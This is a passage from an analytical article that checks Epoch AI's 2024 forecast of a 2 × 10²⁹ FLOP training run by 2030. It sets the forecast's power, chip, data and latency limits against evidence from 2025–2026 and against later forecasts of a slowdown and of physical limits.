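| Power | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Communication delay | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 2 × 10³¹ |

The middle estimate for chips is Epoch AI's median. The others are geometric midpoints of the ranges, which only approximate its medians.

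The data limit follows from a rule of thumb:

**training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens**

Under the Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model, developers make the best use of a given amount of computing by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. The indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens of unique text, enough to train a 25-trillion-parameter model using 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might triple the data. Developers can also train on text generated by other models, though Epoch AI guessed that this would double the computing a run needs.

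Communication delay limits training because some steps must happen in order. A model processes each batch of data layer by layer, first forwards and then backwards, and the chips exchange results along the way. Inside one eight-GPU server, this takes at least 110 microseconds per layer and batch. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so the total delay grows with model size. With batches of 60 million tokens, a nine-month run could reach about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Very large models also need exchanges between servers, which reduces this to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

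### The power calculation step by step

Epoch AI first calculated how much power the 2030 run would need:

1. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts each, including servers and cooling, they needed 27 MW.
2. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times larger.
3. Chips would do four times as much work per watt by 2030, at the historical improvement of 28% a year.
4. A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double that.
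5. Runs would last three times as long, which spreads the same energy over more days.
6. Together, steps 3 to 5 save a factor of 24. The run therefore needs about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 GW.

It then estimated how much power one company could get in the United States:

1. All US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW. Growth of 15% a year would bring this to 90 GW by 2030.
2. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI.
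3. The largest company would have a third of that and could put 80% of its share into one run. This gives 8 GW.

The supply of 8 GW exceeds the demand of 6 GW, but not by much. The result depends heavily on the growth rate in the first supply step, because the 30 GW for AI is the difference between two much larger numbers. The company would get about 3 GW if total capacity grew by 10% a year, and 16 GW if it grew by 20%. On the demand side, the longer training time has the largest effect after the chips. If runs stayed as short as Llama's 72 days, the 2030 run would need 17 GW.

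### Construction and spending ran ahead

Epoch AI expected single campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and the first passed 1 GW in 2026. New Carlisle has 1,037 MW of IT power, or about 1.2 GW with cooling. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the record for one site doubles every ten months. Short delays are still common. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of total power in February 2026, but the site did so in June.

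Total power for AI has also grown faster than in the 2024 calculation. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If OpenAI reaches the "low double-digit" gigawatts it forecasts for 2027, it will have more total power than Epoch AI thought the best-supplied company could put into a single training run in 2030.

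Epoch AI assumed that the number of chips made would grow by 30–100% a year and that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the last. The total computing power of the chips made each year would therefore grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold annually. By Epoch AI's count, it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The forecast was also right about what would limit production. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than processors, limited output in 2025.

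Energy efficiency is roughly on trend for Nvidia's chips. Colossus 2 has computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s on 946 MW, or 1.0 to 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent with cooling. Improving 28% a year from 1.7 kW would have given about 1.1 kW by mid-2026. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's Trainium chips, needs 1.6 kW per H100-equivalent, hardly an improvement on the H100.

In 2024 Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay for such a training run, since the chips alone might cost $200 billion. Two years later, the industry was spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres. The five largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on construction and equipment than their businesses brought in, so further growth increasingly depends on lenders and investors. Anthropic's computing costs have grown about fourfold a year since 2023, and OpenAI's threefold.

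### One run gets a smaller share

The forecast's weakest assumption was how companies would divide their chips. Epoch AI expected the largest company to have a third of the supply and to use 80% of that for one training run, or 26% of the total supply. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only 10–15% of the AI computing power operating worldwide. Google owned about a quarter of all the chips sold, but its AI laboratory, DeepMind, probably used less than half of Google's share.

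The 80% figure came from the following argument. If a company uses as much computing to serve its current model as to train it, and its training runs grow fourfold a year, next year's run will need much more computing than serving this year's model. In practice, AI's power demand has split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. Even within research budgets, final training runs make up a minority of the spending, based on accounts from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

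If one company has 12% of the world's computing power and uses a third of it for one run, the run gets 4% of the world total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents for six months. The world would need about 77 million in total if the run got 26% of them, and 500 million if it got 4%. About 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 77 million in mid-2027 and 500 million in mid-2029. The forecast could therefore still be right despite the error about shares, as long as chip production keeps growing quickly. If the total only doubled each year, it would not reach 500 million until the second half of 2030, too late to finish a six-month run that year.

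The forecast concerns training, so it is of little use for estimating how many agents can run. But after a training run ends, a company can use the same chips to run the finished model.

### What developers no longer disclose

The forecast was mainly about the size of the largest training run, which has become hard to check. The largest known run is still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was ahead of the trend, since fourfold growth from the largest runs of 2024 would have given about 2 × 10²⁶. The trend implies roughly 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, and no developer has reported a run of that size. But Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025, so this doesn't show that growth has stopped.

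The hardware for such a run exists. The chips at Colossus 2 could perform about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. This is an upper estimate for xAI, which shares the site with Anthropic and other users.

| Assumption | 2024 forecast | Late 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest campus | 1–5 GW by 2030 | 1.2 GW | Ahead |
| Computing power of new chips | 1.9 to 2.9 times a year | 2.5 times a year | Within range |
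| Site power per H100-equivalent | About 1.1 kW by mid-2026 | 1.0–1.2 kW (Nvidia), 1.6 kW (Amazon) | On trend for Nvidia |
| One run's share of all AI computing | 26% | Perhaps 4% | Far behind |
| Largest run | About 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ known | Unknown |
| Length of runs | Three times longer by 2030 | Rarely disclosed | Unknown |

There is some evidence of single training runs using several sites. Google had trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centres by 2024, and Meta's later test with 98,000 GPUs covered four buildings. Neither shows how well a run of several gigawatts would work across distant regions. Epoch AI's calculation suggests that distance itself is a minor problem. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000 km loop of fibre linking the main US sites, and each exchange of gradients needs two trips. A 300-day run therefore has time for 240 million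 exchanges, enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The amount of data in each exchange is harder to deal with. With one modern network switch, each exchange for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds, which would limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Operators can install more switches and fibre in parallel, which Epoch AI expected to cost little compared with the chips.

### Later forecasts

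Epoch AI's later work mostly supported its first forecast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months. If this continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. In a white paper with EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW, compared with 6 GW in the first calculation.

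Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again concluded that growth could continue to the end of the decade. It gave three credible reasons the trend could change: a shift in investors' mood or in regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which could speed progress. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* discloses that Google DeepMind commissioned the study. Google DeepMind has an interest in the answer.

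By May 2026 Epoch AI was more cautious about the years after that. OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing by buying a larger share of the world's chips, which can't go on indefinitely. If two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

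*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on a discussion forum, predicts that training runs will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Progress that recently took six years would then take 20 to 25. The essay also predicts that natural text will run out at about the same time, and suggests that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities a model already has. Toby Ord also expects noticeable slowing from 2027, which is consistent with his disputed estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning.

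A slowdown of this kind would delay the 2030 run by several years. Suppose the largest training run grows fourfold a year from Grok 4 until the end of 2027, when it reaches 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If growth then becomes three and a half times slower, or about 1.5-fold a year, the largest run at the end of 2030 will be 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. The largest run will reach the full figure in 2034.

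The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international group of experts, treats everything from a plateau in AI abilities to rapid acceleration by 2030 as plausible. That range is wider than Epoch AI's partly because it concerns what AI can do. Abilities could level off even if training runs keep growing, or improve quickly without larger runs if researchers find better algorithms.

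### Better algorithms in place of more chips

Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, algorithms matter at least as much as hardware, and five years of better algorithms would be worth about as much as a ten-thousandfold larger training run. But the estimate measures how much less computing developers need to repeat something that AI can already do. It also comes from a period when researchers had more chips to experiment with each year, so progress might slow if the supply of chips stopped growing.

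Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) treats it as plausible that AI systems could improve their own software fast enough to accelerate progress without better chips. The main objection is that testing new ideas requires chips, so even a million automated researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for time in the same data centre.

How serious this is depends on how large the tests must be. Suppose researchers want to improve the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run and have a site like Colossus 2 to themselves:

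| Size of test, as a share of the final run | FLOP per test | Time per test | Tests per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 × 10²⁷ | 26 days | 14 |
| 0.01% | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6 hours | 1,400 |

If only 14 tests a year were possible, more researchers would add little except better choices of what to test. They could try many more ideas with 1,400 tests a year, and smarter researchers would also need fewer tests for each success.

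Small tests work well when results improve smoothly with size, because researchers can extend the curve to larger runs. They work badly for methods that help only large models, or for faults that appear only in large runs, like some of those Meta found in its clusters. Developers spend a large share of their research budgets on work other than final runs, which suggests that they find experiments worth paying for but doesn't show whether those experiments have to be large. The dispute therefore remains open.

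### How far away the physical limits are

Forethought also estimated how much further each source of progress could go before physics stopped it. It calls the work a rough research note.

| Source of progress | Possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Software | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology, current methods | About 200 times |
| Chip technology, any conventional method | About 10⁶ times |
| Chip production, using energy on Earth | About 10⁵ times |
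| Chip production, using all the sun's energy | About 10¹⁴ times |

The limit for chips has the firmest basis. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, so a joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. If each operation erases ten bits, a chip could perform at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Forethought puts today's chips at about 10¹³, a few million times below that. An H100 performs about 3 × 10¹² at its peak, so the gap may be slightly larger. If efficiency improves by 28% a year, current methods would reach their limit in about 21 years and conventional computing in about 60. Reversible computing, if it can be made to work, might go further because it avoids erasing information.

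The software estimate is much less certain. Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations and assumed that a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, a 100,000-fold gap. It then allowed a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for better data and for algorithms better than the brain's. OpenAI has since released models named GPT-6, but they probably used far less computing than Forethought assumed, since all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would have needed more than two years to perform 10²⁹ operations. If today's models learn from less computing than Forethought expected, part of the gap has already closed.

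Of Epoch AI's four limits, only communication delay is tied closely to physics, because signals in fibre can't travel faster than light. It is also the loosest of the four, and larger batches or better networks could loosen it further. Power, the tightest limit, depends on construction. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that if developers paid for all the new gas plants and fuel themselves, their hardware costs would rise by only about 20%, or 40% by 2030. But a transmission line in the United States typically takes about ten years to complete, so one that a utility began planning in late 2026 would probably be finished too late for a training run in 2030.
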